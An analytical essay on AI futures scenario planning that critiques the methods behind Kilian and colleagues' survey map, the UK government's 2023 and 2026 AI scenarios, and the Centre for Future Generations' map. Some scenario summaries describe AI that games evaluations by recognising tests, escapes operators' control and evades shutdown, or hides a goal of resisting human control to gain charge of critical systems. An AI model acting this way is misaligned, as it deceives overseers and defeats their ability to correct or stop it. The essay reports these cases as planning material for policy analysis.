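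A pair of contradictory conditions shows the same thing. "Low" capability means that AI stays roughly where it was in 2022, while a fast takeoff turns human-level AI into superintelligence within days, so the two cannot belong to the same future. Yet their average likelihood is (0.27 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.36, which is higher than the (0.27 + 0.33) ÷ 2 = 0.30 for low capability with a slow takeoff, a compatible pair that forms the core of one of the study's own scenarios.

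The underlying problem is that nobody judged any pairs. Each respondent gave at most 46 likelihood ratings, while a consistency check would have needed up to 981 judgements about pairs. Kilian and colleagues understandably didn't ask volunteers for that many, having already split the survey into short versions that took under five minutes. A facilitated group could have needed fewer judgements, since the 14 parameters form only 91 pairs and the group could have skipped many of them.

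A less demanding survey would have had each respondent choose one value for each of the 14 parameters. Each set of answers would have been a complete configuration that at least one informed person thought might be consistent. Clustering the 79 configurations would have shown which values experts expect to see in the same world, though it wouldn't have proved that other combinations were impossible.

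### What the correlations show

In the third step, Kilian and colleagues used correlations as another way to look for relationships. A correlation close to 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and a correlation close to −1 means that one set rises as the other falls. They found correlations of 0.994 between the main risk and the technical safety risk, 0.993 between the timeline and the type of developer, and −0.9 between the accelerant and international governance. They suggested that a change in one value, such as a compute overhang, could influence another, such as AGI.

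Kilian, Ventura and Bailey don't specify what observations the coefficients are calculated from. If the coefficients compare respondents, a high correlation between fast takeoff and arrival within 20 years would mean that people who expect one also tend to expect the other. This would be good evidence about schools of thought in AI safety, but much weaker evidence that short timelines cause fast takeoffs, because people in one school may have read the same arguments. It also wouldn't show which values are compatible, because respondents who give high ratings to everything can make even mutually exclusive values correlate positively.

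This is a particular problem for correlations between whole parameters. To calculate them, Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of each parameter's values. But if a respondent gave the three timelines probabilities that added up to 1, their average would always be one third, whether she expected AGI next year or in 2100. Any variation in the average likelihood therefore comes mostly from how readily people gave high ratings, and the near-perfect correlation between timeline and developer may reflect little else.

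Kilian and colleagues built a network from the correlations between individual values, then used an algorithm to find communities, which are groups of values with many links to each other and few to the rest. They describe one of the two communities it found as leaning towards fast takeoff and centralised diffusion, and the other towards slower or more distributed development. Four values connected the two: system failures, goal misalignment, inner misalignment and the arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years.

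Judging by the impact scores, a simpler description is that the algorithm roughly separated what respondents feared from what they welcomed. Kilian and colleagues' lists of the two communities' members include 33 of the 46 rated values. Those in the fast community all have an impact of 0.53 or more, and those in the slow community all have 0.56 or less. Neither community describes a possible future, since the fast one includes both an individual and an institution as the first developer, and the slow one includes both moderate and strong international governance.

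### The four scenarios

For the fourth step, Kilian and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres among the data points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Here the points were pairs of values, and the algorithm compared their averaged scores, so the pairs in a cluster have similar scores, whether or not those pairs could occur together.

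Kilian and colleagues chose four clusters, matched each value to the cluster where it scored highest, and wrote up the results:

| Parameter | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | low | moderate | ecology of interacting systems | AGI |
| Takeoff | slow | moderate, competitive | unexpected | fast |
| Diffusion | decentralised | multipolar | multipolar | centralised |
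| Arrival of advanced AI | after 2062 | 2042 to 2062 | 2042 to 2062 | before 2042 |
| Race dynamics | isolation | monopolisation | monopolisation | arms race |
| Technical route | new paradigm | embodiment | hybrid paradigm, new insight | current paradigm, compute overhang |
| Main danger | misuse, especially cyberattacks | structural | goal misalignment | failures and influence-seeking |
| Region | US or Europe | the West | the West | Asia |

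In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic and the big technology companies lose their lead in research. Scattered online communities look for new approaches, perhaps through quantum machine learning, and governments mostly worry about cyberattacks. In *Accelerating Change*, companies overtake states as the main centres of power, and technology moves faster than institutions can follow.

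*Shadow Intelligent Networks* draws on the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems together do what one general system might do. Researchers discover that general abilities arise when machines communicate across intelligent networks, and the danger comes from self-organising groups of agents. In *Emergence*, governments treat AI as a strategic asset, and some companies work with the military or are nationalised. Successive versions of existing systems become more capable until a compute overhang produces a sudden leap.

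*Emergence* is the clearest example of what clustering by score does. It has the highest-impact value on nine parameters: AGI, centralised diffusion, fast takeoff, the current paradigm, a compute overhang, arrival within 20 years, an arms race, influence-seeking, and the Asia-Pacific region. Respondents thought advanced AI would be far more dangerous if it came from Asia (0.66) than from the United States or Western Europe (0.20), so Asia was grouped with the other high-impact values. Nothing in the study suggests that a fast takeoff is less possible in California, so a war planner who took the scenario at face value could easily prepare for one in the wrong place.

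Kilian and colleagues also describe *Emergence* as less likely than the other three scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their own scores. *Emergence* and *Balancing Act* both specify values for capability, diffusion, takeoff, paradigm, timeline, race dynamics and region, and the average likelihood of those seven values is 0.50 for *Emergence* and 0.48 for *Balancing Act*. If the scores were probabilities, the least likely value would be a better guide than the average, since no scenario can be more probable than any one of its parts. The probability of *Emergence* would then be at most 0.38, the score for its centralised diffusion, and that of *Balancing Act* at most 0.27, the score for its low capability.

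### Exploration, prediction and Katzke's objection

Kilian and colleagues acknowledged that experts have a poor record of predicting AI and that people overweight recent events and evidence for what they already believe. Many respondents found impact hard to judge, which may be why so few rated it. Participants also objected that some parameters depended on others and that some values did not exclude each other. Kilian and colleagues responded by having people rate each value on its own and dealing with the dependencies separately, but the later steps could use only those individual ratings.

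Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's main defence is that the map is for exploration, not prediction. Kilian had already written in the call for participants that the ratings were meant to create a range from mild to dangerous and from unlikely to likely, and did not need to be read as forecasts. This is a reasonable answer to a critic who objects that 0.66 is the wrong number for multipolar diffusion. The method also produced some combinations that a writer starting from a familiar story would probably have missed. In *Accelerating Change*, for instance, safety standards and governance improve even though a few giant companies are taking control of whole industries.

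That defence doesn't justify leaving out the consistency check, though. An analyst exploring possible futures has to be able to tell surprising combinations from impossible ones, and the averages can't be used to distinguish them.

Katzke raised a different objection in the scenario-planning post for Convergence Analysis. He credited Kilian and colleagues with reducing millions of configurations to a number people can reason about. But the relationships between the parameters come from expert forecasts, so the four scenarios describe clusters of opinion and predict the future only as well as the experts do. Katzke had reasons to doubt the experts' accuracy. In a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers disagreed widely and changed their answers with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did only slightly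 better than chance.

The objection is correct but understates the problem, because it rests on the assumption that the experts' forecasts contained relationships between parameters and that the method extracted them. Even if the experts were infallible and knew that two values each had a probability of 50 per cent, the chance of both occurring could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, while the average of the two probabilities would always be 50 per cent. Better forecasts of single values would make the individual scores more accurate, but would not show which values belong in the same scenario.

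### The timelines four years later

The survey's timelines reflect what people thought in 2022. The first version of the paper came out a few weeks before ChatGPT, and its examples of recent breakthroughs are Google's language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato, which could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Kilian and colleagues noted that many researchers had already brought their estimates forward by decades. They quoted one, Connor Leahy, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent.

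Mainstream opinion has since shifted towards the survey's least likely answer. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judged it plausible that AGI would emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, which is close to the survey's "most cognitive tasks of a human being". Almost all of their window fits the survey's "under 20 years" answer, which scored 0.42 in 2022, marginally less than "over 40 years".

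By late 2026, AI systems were so far beyond those of 2022 that "low" capability no longer described a possible future. The *Balancing Act* scenario depends on low capability. An analyst could keep its retreat from globalisation and its decentralised research, but would have to write a different story around them.

Of the four scenarios, only *Emergence* has advanced AI arriving before 2042, and it also has a takeoff lasting days, a single secretive project and an Asian developer. None of the four describes AGI arriving in the 2030s, with a takeoff over a few years and several companies competing at the front. Yet the full map has 419,904 configurations that combine an arrival within 20 years, multipolar diffusion and a moderate, competitive takeoff. The scenarios omit these because respondents rated an early arrival as much more harmful than the other two features, which grouped it with the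 rest of the alarming values.

Planners also need to know how long businesses and governments would take to adopt high-level AI, which even an accurate timeline would have left out. The survey asked when someone would develop high-level AI and included a parameter for how widely systems would be available at that moment, but it had none for adoption time. Sarma and colleagues point out that most AGI forecasts concern when someone demonstrates a capability, and fewer concern its use across the economy.

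### Kilian's later work

The 2022 survey treated structural risk, misuse and failures as alternative values of its "main risk" parameter. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) argues that most AI risks have structural causes. For example, a company under pressure from competitors might release a system before testing it properly, and the system might then fail or help an attacker. On this view, the three values don't exclude each other, and a new map would have to separate the pressures on developers from the harms that follow.

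The paper also includes a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, each marked to show whether the cause increases or decreases the effect. In the diagram, for instance, race dynamics raise the chance of conflict and disinformation lowers trust. These are Kilian's own judgements and a reader may dispute them, but each is a direct claim about how two features of the world interact. The 2022 ratings included no such claims.

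To build on this, Kilian proposed an index of structural risk with four components: how quickly AI is spreading, how far businesses and armed forces have integrated it, whether policy is improving, and how dependent people and organisations have become. The index could supply starting conditions for agent-based simulations, in which artificial companies, states and other actors follow programmed rules over hundreds or thousands of runs. Writing these rules would force an analyst to spell out how a government reacts when it distrusts a rival, or what a laboratory does when a competitor gets ahead. Kilian warned that a model with too many agents would be useless, and suggested testing the resulting scenarios in wargames.

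Simulations could also add the order of events, which a morphological map leaves out. Kilian, who now works at RAND, revised the paper in May 2025. The revised version describes how to construct the index and the simulations but reports no results from either.

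## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios, 2023 and 2026

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which brings scientific advice into policymaking, asked experts whether two values could hold in the same future, a question not included in the 2022 survey. The result was *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a set of five futures that government departments can use to test their policies.

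GO-Science worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Over 70 experts from companies, universities and government departments took part in workshops or commented on drafts. The report is dated January 2024, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. In June 2026, GO-Science released a revised set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it wrote with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

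### Five parameters with two extremes each

For the 2023 set, GO-Science began with a list of 27 uncertainties, grouped them into five parameters, and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 on each:

| Parameter | Low extreme | High extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | gradual improvement; systems respond to prompts under human oversight | an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself |
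| Access | controlled: big technology companies own most systems, which need a lot of computing power | open: start-ups and open-source developers compete, and systems need less computing power |
| Safety | safety measures fall behind, and critical systems rely on AI anyway | safety measures keep pace, and models follow widely accepted values |
| Use | AI plays a small part in daily life, and public sentiment is negative | AI plays a large part in daily life, and public sentiment is positive |
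| Global cooperation | countries regulate in different directions, with more conflict | countries share resources and align their regulations, with less conflict |

Each extreme combines several features. If each of the 27 uncertainties had two values, there would be 2²⁷ configurations, or about 134 million. Grouping them reduced this to a number a workshop can handle, but it also excluded every future in which only some of an extreme's features occur. GO-Science still wrote one such future. In its scenario about job losses, a few technology giants control AI even though their specialised systems need somewhat less computing power, and AI spreads through the economy while the public turns against it.

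### From 32 combinations to 13 to 5

Two extremes on each of five parameters give 32 configurations, as in the toy map. GO-Science tested each extreme against every other, using morphological analysis and a visual planning technique called impact mapping. It eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Expert votes then helped it choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting.

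GO-Science did not publish the excluded combinations. The method chapter gives only the counts, with 19 configurations dropped as incoherent and eight more at the voting stage. No appendix explains which pairs failed or why, which 13 configurations made the shortlist, or how the experts voted. Readers therefore can't find out at which stage a particular future was excluded. The record that Ritchey tells groups to keep would have shown this.

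### The 2023 scenarios and their scores

GO-Science replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5 when it wrote up the five scenarios. A 5 means open access on the access scale and safe systems on the safety scale.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
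| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. The big laboratories catch up within a few weeks, but by then attackers have the new tools too. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, the technology behaves as its operators expect and puts many people out of work. In *AI "Wild West"*, many moderately capable systems crowd the market, some of them from authoritarian states, and there is more fraud and impersonation than the authorities can handle.

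In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, a company launches a system it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed checks, but the evaluators can't tell whether it passed because it is safe or because it recognised that they were testing it. In *AI Disappoints*, systems remain too inaccurate for many purposes, and investors move their money into fusion energy and quantum computing.

Four of the 25 scores are 3, a moderate value, but the experts tested only the two extremes. *AI "Wild West"* has a 3 for both capability and use, so it could have come from any of four of the original 32 configurations. *AI Disrupts the Workforce* and *AI Disappoints* could each have come from two. GO-Science had called the two-extreme scheme "an unrealistically binary simplification" and planned to restore the detail at the end. This is sensible because a moderate value usually conflicts with fewer things than an extreme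 one, but it means that nobody outside the project can match the published scenarios to the shortlist.

### What the experts may have excluded

GO-Science did publish notes on which values the experts considered most coherent with each other:

| Value | Fits best with |
|---|---|
| Lower capability | open access, less safety |
| Higher capability | controlled access, less safety, less cooperation |
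| Controlled access | higher capability, higher use, more cooperation |
| Open access | lower capability, less safety |
| Less safety | open access, higher capability |
| More safety | higher use, more cooperation |
| Lower use | open access, less safety |
| Higher use | controlled access, more safety, more cooperation |
| Less cooperation | less safety, higher capability |
| More cooperation | controlled access, more safety, higher use |

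The experts expected open-source developers to catch up if progress slowed, and safety measures to fall behind if it sped up. They also thought large corporations were better at getting people to adopt a technology.

These are 14 of the 40 possible pairs, counting each once. The excluded pairs can't simply be the opposites of these, because the experts linked less safety with both lower and higher capability. Excluding every opposite pair would have ruled out all safe futures, yet three of the five scenarios score 4 or 5 on safety.

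If scores of 1 and 2 count as the low extreme and scores of 4 and 5 as the high one, the five scenarios contain 24 of the 40 pairs. Those pairs must have passed the check, unless GO-Science moved a score across the midpoint afterwards. Five more are on the experts' list of best fits, so the excluded pairs are probably among the other 11.

It takes at least four excluded pairs to leave exactly 13 configurations. One set that works is:

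- lower capability with higher use, which leaves 24
- higher use with less safety, which leaves 20
- less safety with more cooperation, which leaves 16
- more cooperation with open access, which leaves 13

All four sound reasonable. Few people would rely heavily on weak or dangerous systems, and governments that align their rules would probably make AI safer. All four can also be challenged. For example, countries could cooperate by developing an open model together. But at least five other sets of four, drawn from the same 11 pairs, also leave 13 configurations and keep all five published scenarios, so the published numbers aren't enough to identify which pairs the experts ruled out.

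*AI Disappoints* made the final five despite departing far from the experts' expectations. Leaving aside its middling cooperation score, none of its pairs is on the best-fit list. Four directly contradict the list: lower capability with controlled access, lower capability with more safety, low use with controlled access, and low use with more safety. The scenario's story explains some of this, because slow progress gives safety researchers time for breakthroughs. It doesn't explain the access score of 1, since GO-Science also wrote that the slowdown lets open-source developers catch up.

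### Why the 2023 set has no benign future

A fairly happy future with higher capability, controlled access, more safety, higher use and more cooperation contains six of the 14 best-fit pairs on the experts' list, and no configuration contains more. Only the configuration behind *Unpredictable Advanced AI* and its low-capability counterpart also contain six. The experts may still have ruled the happy future out because they thought higher capability could set off an arms race. But GO-Science gave a different reason for leaving such futures out, and explicitly said they weren't implausible.

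GO-Science deliberately included no benign scenario. Departments need to see how a new policy would change a future, so the office kept new UK government interventions out of the scenarios. Most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require such interventions, so a benign scenario would have contained the policies that departments were supposed to test.

This exclusion is based on purpose, and GO-Science labelled it clearly, as Ritchey requires. The rule makes sense for a stress test, since a policy that works in five difficult futures will probably work in an easy one. But the office didn't say whether it applied the rule during the consistency check, at the vote or while writing the stories, so the 13 survivors might include several pleasant futures or none.

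The rule that keeps UK policy out of the scenarios probably also explains the low scores for global cooperation in the last column of the score table, which average 1.8 and never exceed 3. At the high extreme of that parameter, countries align their regulations, which the UK could hardly do without new regulations of its own. Global cooperation therefore consists partly of government policy, although the office treated it as part of the outside world.

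That matters for any policy that relies on other countries. Suppose a department proposes to let AI companies skip British safety tests if they have passed equivalent tests abroad. This works only if governments agree on what the tests should measure, and none of the five scenarios describes such an agreement. The closest are *AI Disappoints*, where governments become more willing to cooperate, and *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, where they make some progress on safety measures but can't agree on how to make the newest systems safe. The proposal would therefore probably look weak across the set, because it would never be tested under the conditions it needs. It is also unsurprising that GO-Science found stronger international collaboration desirable in every scenario, since none scores above the midpoint for it.

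### Six parameters and a scale that moves

By 2026, GO-Science considered the old set out of date. AI systems had become much more autonomous, companies were investing far more, and China had become the leader in open-weight models. The office decided that its five parameters still covered the main uncertainties, but rearranged them in response to reviewers' comments:

| 2023 parameter | 2026 parameter | What moved |
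|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability | gains limits on computing power and data |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access | loses those limits |
| Safety | Security | gains malicious use |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption | loses malicious use and the effects on jobs |
| none | Labour displacement | takes over the effects on jobs |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation | new name only |

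The most important change is the new parameter, because the 2023 set included effects on jobs under "use" and so couldn't separate a future in which AI helps most workers from one in which it replaces them. The lists of what each parameter covers also show the change to malicious use, which GO-Science did not announce. Under the 2023 definition, a reliable model could count as safe even if criminals used it constantly, but a 2026 security score has to reflect criminal use as well.

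GO-Science also redefined the scale so that scores of 1 and 5 mark the limits of what it considered plausible by 2030, not an absolute minimum and maximum. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use. A 5 for security allows for some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it.

A relative scale keeps the map useful as the technology advances, but it makes comparisons between the two sets easy to misread. The successor to *AI "Wild West"* has a capability score of 1, down from 3, although its AI systems are much stronger. They run cyberattacks that last for weeks, while the earlier scenario was about cloned voices, fake videos and convincing scams. The score fell because progress in the new scenario is slow by the standards of 2026.

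The top score on the cooperation scale also requires less cooperation in 2026 than it did in 2023. In 2023, a 5 meant that countries shared resources and aligned their regulations, and that there was less conflict in the world. In 2026, it means that strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue, but supply chains are fairly stable and nations agree on shared standards for governing AI. Some futures that would have scored a 3 or 4 on the 2023 scale could now score a 5.

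### The 2026 scenarios

GO-Science organised the new set around three possible paths for capability:

| Path | What AI can do by 2030 | Capability score | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks; writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work | 1 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | matches most people at most cognitive tasks; completes some projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer | 3 | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
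| Progress takes off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; automated AI research speeds up further progress | 5 | Take-Off |

Each scenario then has a score on all six parameters:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
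| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In *Slow Burn*, AI shares fall sharply in 2028, and shortages of computing power and specialised data hold back progress. Companies worry about reliability and legal liability, so they give AI little autonomy. *Open Frontier* has the same level of AI capability, but conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips, and both businesses and attackers turn to cheap open-weight models. Occasionally a system escapes its operators' control, gathers resources and evades shutdown.

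In *Transformation Economy*, two US companies hold nearly the whole market. Firms automate office work so quickly that only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The lost spending cancels out almost all the economic growth that AI should have brought, and much of the profit goes abroad. In *Take-Off*, a partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls the best systems. During training, the most advanced of these acquired a goal of resisting human control. It hides this well enough that people dismiss the warning signs and put it in charge of critical systems.

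*Augmented Growth* is the new scenario. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers and governments into serious safety work, and allied countries have agreed on standards. Legal requirements, social expectations and shortages of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and the economy grows at the rate of the early 2000s. GO-Science added the scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, effectively dropping the 2023 ban on largely favourable futures.

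The rule against UK policy interventions formally remained, but *Augmented Growth* is hard to reconcile with it. The countries behind the shared standards include the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, so the UK government has presumably helped to write them. Public services have also improved greatly, which would require many decisions by British ministries. The experts of 2023 had said that good outcomes needed government action, and *Augmented Growth*, the first favourable scenario, seems to support that view. A department can still use the scenario to test a policy, but it first has to check whether the scenario already includes that policy.

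The new parameter is useful here because *Augmented Growth* and *Take-Off* both score 4 for adoption, but labour displacement is 2 in one and 5 in the other. It is harder to tell why jobs survive. *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* have the same capability score but differ on all five of the other parameters, including by two points on distribution and four on cooperation, so comparing them does not show what causes their different job markets. A version of *Transformation Economy* with several competing companies and everything else unchanged would show whether concentration makes much difference to employment.

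### What survived from 2023

An annex to the revised report pairs each new scenario with its nearest predecessor. Putting the two sets of scores side by side shows what GO-Science changed:

| 2026 scenario | 2023 predecessor | Changed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | access 1 to 3, adoption 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | capability 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | none | all new |
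| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | capability 4 to 3, security 5 to 4, adoption 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI | access 1 to 2, security 4 to 1, adoption 5 to 4, cooperation 2 to 1 |

The four scenarios with predecessors have 20 scores on the five older parameters, and 10 of these stayed the same. The annex gives reasons for six of the other 10. In one of the six, GO-Science mistakenly writes that access in *Slow Burn* rose to 2, but the scenario itself has a 3.

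Some changes repair weaknesses in the 2023 set. Adoption rose in *Transformation Economy* because, as GO-Science points out, AI can't displace large numbers of workers unless many firms use it. The higher access score in *Slow Burn* fits a scenario where open-source developers catch up, as they already did in the text of *AI Disappoints*.

In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, neither the characters nor the reader knows whether the system is dangerous. Because security drops from 4 to 1 in *Take-Off*, the reader knows that the system is dangerous, though the characters are still unsure. This makes *Take-Off* better for working out how to detect and survive a deceptive system, but worse for practising a decision on ambiguous evidence, when shutting down a safe system would also be a serious mistake.

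The merger also left the set without a future in which highly capable AI is fully open. *Unpredictable Advanced AI* scored 5 for both capability and access, but in the 2026 set, no scenario with a capability score above 1 scores more than 3 for access. GO-Science had reasons to expect this, since the most advanced systems need vast amounts of computing power and data. But its own evidence shows open-weight models matching closed ones after about three months. It described that lag as relevant to the race between developers but "almost nothing" for adoption across society. Departments would have benefited from at least one scenario in which the lag stays that short while capability keeps rising.

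### No sign of a new consistency check

Six parameters with two extremes each give 64 configurations, and the full five-point scale gives 15,625 (5⁶). Checking the extremes would have required judging 60 pairs of values. Twenty of those pairs involve labour displacement, which the 2023 check didn't cover as a separate parameter. The five-point scale would have required judging 375 pairs.

GO-Science says that the 2026 scenarios use the same methodology as the earlier set, but it describes the elimination, the shortlist and the vote only for 2023. For the revision, it reports reviewing the parameters, rewriting the evidence, updating the scales and testing the drafts in workshops and peer review. This, and the fact that four of the scenarios derive from earlier ones, suggests that the office edited its old selection and added one scenario rather than choosing again from the 64. It may have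 rechecked the 64 without reporting it.

The workshops and reviews may well have caught outright contradictions in the five scenarios. A consistency check also shows what other scenarios are possible. The workshops and reviews couldn't do this, because someone improving five existing scenarios has no particular reason to notice a coherent sixth.

The closest thing to a check is a series of tables on how each parameter relates to the others. For example, GO-Science notes that significant labour displacement would require higher adoption. A strict reading would exclude configurations that combine low adoption with high displacement, reducing the total from 64 to 48. But GO-Science immediately adds that even uneven adoption could displace many workers, so the note describes a tendency rather than ruling out that combination.

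Other entries seem hastily edited. The 2023 scenarios linked lower capability to less safety, on the grounds that misuse could still grow even if systems were weaker. The 2026 scenarios use the same argument to support the opposite conclusion, that lower capability goes with higher security. Another entry links wider access to lower global cooperation, but the reason given, that lower computing needs would help open-source developers compete, has nothing to do with cooperation.

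The link between access and adoption also changed direction. The 2023 experts associated high use with controlled access, because big corporations are good at selling technology to the masses. In 2026 GO-Science associated high adoption with wide access, because anyone can use a capable open model, though it allowed that a concentrated market could also lead to high adoption. Both arguments are plausible, and a group assessing this pair would probably have left the cells open. *Transformation Economy*, which has the lowest level of access and the highest level of adoption, fits the 2023 view better.

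All five scenarios go against at least one of the 2026 tendencies, which is acceptable because a good story can explain the exception. For example, low security is supposed to hold adoption back, but *Take-Off* combines a 1 for security with a 4 for adoption. The combination is coherent because the system conceals its flaws and governments are afraid of falling behind. The security parameter describes actual security, but people decide whether to use a system based on how secure it seems.

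### Does more capable AI mean more widely used AI?

The whole set reflects GO-Science's general assumption that higher capability drives higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The scores follow this closely. The two scenarios with a capability score of 1 have adoption scores of 1 and 3, and the other three have adoption scores of 4 or 5. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since adoption peaks in *Transformation Economy* rather than *Take-Off*, but no scenario combines strong capability with weak adoption.

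The office compared the speed of AI adoption in three of the scenarios with that of earlier technologies. In *Slow Burn*, businesses adopt AI about as fast as businesses adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. The comparison is with the internet for *Open Frontier* and with smartphones for *Augmented Growth*. In *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, adoption is faster than for any earlier technology.

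GO-Science's high-adoption scenarios depend on several conditions: investment in computing power accelerates, AI becomes much cheaper than a human worker for the same job, organisations change how they work, neither regulation nor public backlash hinders adoption, and the UK keeps its access to foreign models. Better AI could help reduce the cost and perhaps increase investment. It would do little to secure British access to American systems, and it might make a backlash more likely.

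GO-Science acknowledges the problem. It warns that highly capable AI could still be little used if access is heavily restricted or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers persist, in which case fewer people would lose their jobs. It adds that a lack of computing power, energy or infrastructure could hold back widespread use in many futures. By its account, capability was already ahead of adoption in 2026, when AI surpassed experts in certain domains but only about one firm in four used it, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

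The caveat applies to a large part of the map. If capability can be 1, 3 or 5 and each of the other five parameters can take any of five scores, there are 3 × 5⁵ = 9,375 configurations. Two-fifths of them, or 3,750, have a capability score of at least 3 and an adoption score of 3 or less. Many of these will be incoherent for other reasons, but the assumption leaves all of them without a scenario.

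Because of this gap, a finance ministry that used only the 2026 set would expect capable AI to bring either strong growth or mass unemployment within a few years. It would have no scenario in which AI is impressive but most firms barely use it, and neither the extra tax revenue nor the mass redundancies arrive by 2030. The 2023 set did include a similar scenario, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which combined a 5 for capability with a 2 for use.

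## The Centre for Future Generations' map of nine yes-or-no parameters

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that advises policymakers on new technologies, published four exclusions, with the parameter values they apply to. GO-Science, by contrast, published the number of combinations it had dropped, but not which ones. CFG doesn't say how many configurations remain, but if those four exclusions are the full list, 210 out of 512 do. The rules contain several mistakes, which outsiders can find because CFG made the rules public.

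CFG built the map between August 2024 and April 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. CFG chose morphological analysis because it can handle more than two parameters and because Norway's defence planners had used it. In support, CFG also cites the UK government's AI 2030 scenarios, which used the same method.

### From 25 candidates to nine

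CFG began with parameters that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions, what to put in an international agreement or which safety research to fund. It calls this criterion decision relevance. CFG reports 25 candidate parameters, but its published lists contain 22.

To shorten the list, CFG applied a criterion it calls causal independence, under which each parameter should add something the others don't determine. It dropped ten candidates as "upstream", meaning they matter mainly through their influence on another parameter. For instance, a global recession would make larger models harder to fund, which would delay automated AI research. CFG dropped three more as "downstream" because they mostly follow from the parameters it kept.

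Takeoff speed was one of the upstream candidates. CFG defined a sudden takeoff as a leading developer going from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in under a month. It dropped the parameter because it thought such a jump would mostly make misalignment more likely. But takeoff speed also affects how long governments have to negotiate a treaty and, if a lead grows over time, how many developers are still competitive at the end. The most disputed exclusion in the toy map concerned the link between takeoff speed and the number of competitive developers, which can't be represented with CFG's nine parameters.

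CFG dropped the parameter for job loss, which it had defined as US unemployment at least 5 percentage points above the level expected without AI. It reasoned that unemployment depends largely on how autonomously AI systems can work, which the parameter for automated research partly captures. That reasoning seems too simple, because two of the UK's 2026 scenarios, *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, combine equally capable AI with very different levels of job loss.

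The nine remaining parameters aren't independent either. CFG says that open weights make large-scale misuse much more likely, that misuse could change the chances of an arms race or a treaty, and that a clear front-runner would have more time to work on alignment. CFG removed takeoff speed for being upstream of other parameters, and several of the nine would count as upstream by the same standard. Still, CFG had to limit the list, and each near-duplicate it dropped would have needed its own exclusions later.

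### The nine thresholds

Each parameter is a question with a yes-or-no answer, and CFG gave most of them a measurable threshold:

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | agents can make all of AI research and development at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
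| Guardrails against misuse | safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools prevent any misuse that kills over a million people, does over $100 billion of damage or shifts election results by more than 3 per cent |
| Scalable alignment | there is a known method that makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
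| Clear front-runner | one company, government project or international consortium is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open weights | anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China rivalry | both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion or nationalisations, to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
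| Multilateral safety agreement | at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement that restricts the development of models above some threshold |

These definitions are much more precise than the extremes in the UK's 2023 set, each of which bundled several features together. In 2030, people could look up whether anyone had released a model above 10²⁷ operations, but they could argue for a long time about whether access to AI was "open".

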